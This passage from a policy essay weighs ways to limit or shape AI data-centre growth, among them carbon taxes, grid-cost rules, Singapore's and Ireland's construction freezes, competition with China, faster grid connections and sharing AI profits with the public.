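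An environmental tax sets a price for damage and leaves companies to decide how much to build. Suppose gas power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and emits 0.4 kilograms of CO₂. A tax of $100 a tonne adds 4 cents. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of running AI, the total cost rises by only 5%. With a price elasticity of 1.5, customers would buy about 7% less compute, which is roughly two months' growth at the pace of 2025. But any clean power that costs less than 12 cents would be cheaper than gas, so the tax would change the source of the power far more than the amount of computing. That would be good for the climate, but it would disappoint people who think most of the computing is unnecessary.

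Grid-cost rules make a data centre pay for the power plants and lines it needs. Several large companies have promised at the White House to pay these costs, but Sanders wants more than voluntary assurances. Whether a data centre pays in full depends on its contract. If a utility spends $500 million on lines for a data centre and charges for them evenly over 20 years, a company that leaves after five will have paid for only a quarter of them. A minimum payment or an exit fee would protect other customers from having to cover the rest.

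These rules directly address voters' worry about bills, and growth advocates can accept them too, since a project that cannot cover its own costs is probably not worth building. But the rules do not limit companies that can pay. Nelder (2026), in *Data Center Revolt*, complains that asking who pays for the power takes for granted that society has already decided to build. He is right that a data centre can pay a fair electricity bill without being useful, although the same is true of most things that businesses build.

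| Instrument | Certainty of the limit | Cost | Who decides which uses of AI continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| National moratorium | High for new sites; existing ones can use more | High, because it stops useful projects too | Owners of existing data centres and their customers |
| Cap on power | High for power; low for compute | Rises with demand for AI | Officials, or the highest bidders |
| Cap on compute | High if officials can count chips reliably | Rises with demand for AI | Officials, or the highest bidders |
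| Environmental tax | Low | Known in advance for each tonne | Customers, according to what they can pay |
| Grid-cost rules | None | Low, beyond costs that somebody must pay anyway | Customers, according to what they can pay |

A common objection, reflected in the last column, is that scarce compute will go to whoever pays most. An advertiser can outbid a school, and a company short of chips might well cut back its free chatbot first. Officials could reserve part of the supply for schools and clinics, or buy compute for them with the proceeds of a permit auction, but they would then have to judge which uses deserve it. Singapore's government asks mainly about efficiency and sustainability, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024), and a very efficient data centre may still be used only to target advertisements.

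### When the building moves elsewhere

Singapore's moratorium sent much construction across the border to the Malaysian state of Johor. DC Byte (2024) reports that Johor's capacity, including planned sites, had passed 1,500 megawatts by February 2024, with most of the growth coming within three years. That equals 25 years of Singapore's present quota. Cheap land and government incentives also attracted companies, but the credit-rating agency Moody's concluded that Malaysia had benefited directly from the moratorium, according to The Star's *Moody's Ratings* (2024).

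Whether such a move helps the climate depends on the two power supplies. Suppose electricity at the original site emits e₁ per unit and electricity at the new one emits e₂. If a share L of the blocked building moves, total emissions fall only when

L × e₂ < e₁.

If power at the new site is 50% dirtier, a ban cuts emissions only if less than two-thirds of the building moves there. Johor's grid relies heavily on coal, while Singapore's runs almost entirely on gas, so Singapore's moratorium may have raised emissions.

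Moving construction elsewhere can also be an improvement. *Moving bits instead of watts* finds that placing new data centres where energy is plentiful would cut their CO₂ emissions by 37.9%. But a local ban doesn't direct companies to those places, and they may instead choose somewhere with cheap land or weak rules.

The CRU, Ireland's energy regulator, found that data centres caused 85% of the growth in the country's electricity demand between 2015 and 2023. In November 2021 it told grid operators to connect new data centres only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections* describes the result as a moratorium in practice, although the regulator had said it did not want one. The table gives figures from the CSO, Ireland's statistics office.

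| Year | Data centres' electricity use (GWh) | Growth on the year before | Share of Irish electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,030 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

Data centres' electricity use nearly doubled after the freeze began, presumably because sites that already had connections filled up with equipment. But growth slowed to 10% in 2025, when data centres' use worldwide rose by 17%, so the freeze probably had some effect. The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (2026) reports that large companies have also begun to turn away from Dublin because of limited power.

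The freeze gave the regulator time to write better rules, though writing them took four years. Since December 2025, a large new data centre has had to provide its own generation or storage, which must also serve the national market. Within six years of starting up, it must match 80% of its yearly electricity use with additional renewable power from within the country. For a site that draws a steady 100 megawatts, that is about 700 gigawatt-hours a year, or the output of roughly 270 megawatts of wind turbines running at an average of 30% of capacity. If companies comply, the condition will change what they build, which a simple ban could not do. They may still burn gas when there is little wind, and it is too early to tell how many will accept the terms.

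A ban that only moves a data centre can still prevent harm. Turbines in empty desert sicken fewer people than turbines beside Boxtown, and a data centre's water use matters less where rain is plentiful. The gain disappears if the next site is another poor neighbourhood with less power to object.

### What rivals would gain

Senator John Fetterman opposes a moratorium because he refuses to "help hand the lead in AI to China". To counter this risk, the Act would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws yet, so the ban would cut off allies as well as China.

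Since 2022, the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China. If American capacity stopped growing while China's grew 2.5-fold a year, China would catch up in a little over two years. It would probably take longer, because the export ban would force China to rely on its own chips. Fetterman's objection is therefore weak against a pause of a few months but strong against an open-ended halt. It is less persuasive to people who think the race itself is the danger, but they also need China to slow down, and a halt in one country does not ensure that.

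### Building faster

Growth advocates want governments to shorten the wait for permits and power, and Britain is trying to do so. Ofgem (2025), the British energy regulator, reports that the queue of large users waiting for a grid connection grew from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025. That is more than twice the country's peak demand, so many of the projects will never be built. Removing speculative projects from the queue would help housing estates and factories as well as data centres. Since December 2025, the government and Ofgem have had special powers to push through changes to the connection rules, according to CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026).

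Faster grid connections can also help the environment, because companies that cannot wait for the grid often install gas turbines. CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025) explains that Britain also plans cheaper electricity for data centres in some of its "AI Growth Zones". The discount reflects the money saved when a data centre uses wind power that crowded lines could not carry elsewhere. This is reasonable if the discount is no larger than the saving, because other customers pay for any excess.

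New power supply takes longer to arrive than new permits. A nuclear plant can take a decade, and gas plants add to emissions. Building faster also does political damage if it means overriding residents. In the OpenAI-funded survey, 28% of voters said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves. Paying neighbours might work better. The Stargate site in Abilene costs $32 billion, and 1% of that would give $6,400 to each of 50,000 households.

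### Sharing the gains

The Moratorium Act would require AI companies to share their wealth with the American people, but it does not specify how. A tax on profits is the simplest method. Suppose the $720 billion that four technology companies plan to spend in 2026 earns 10% a year, and the government takes half of the profit. Shared equally, that would give each American a little over $100 a year, which would help a poor family slightly but would not replace a lost wage. If AI instead added $3 trillion a year to the economy and the government collected a fifth of it, each person would receive nearly $1,800 a year.

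A dividend funded by AI companies would matter most if AI succeeds, and a government could pass the law now, before those companies become even more powerful. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982. AI profits are harder to tax than oil in the ground, because a company can move them to a country with lower taxes. A tax on the electricity or chips in a data centre would be harder to avoid, but companies would owe it even when they made a loss and would pass some of it on to their customers.

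Public ownership would give citizens a share of the profits without a new tax, and some say in how the compute is used. They would also share the losses if the boom collapsed. A government that depended on income from an AI company would have a reason to overlook the company's pollution or approve an unsafe model, so the officials who regulate the company should not also manage the shares.
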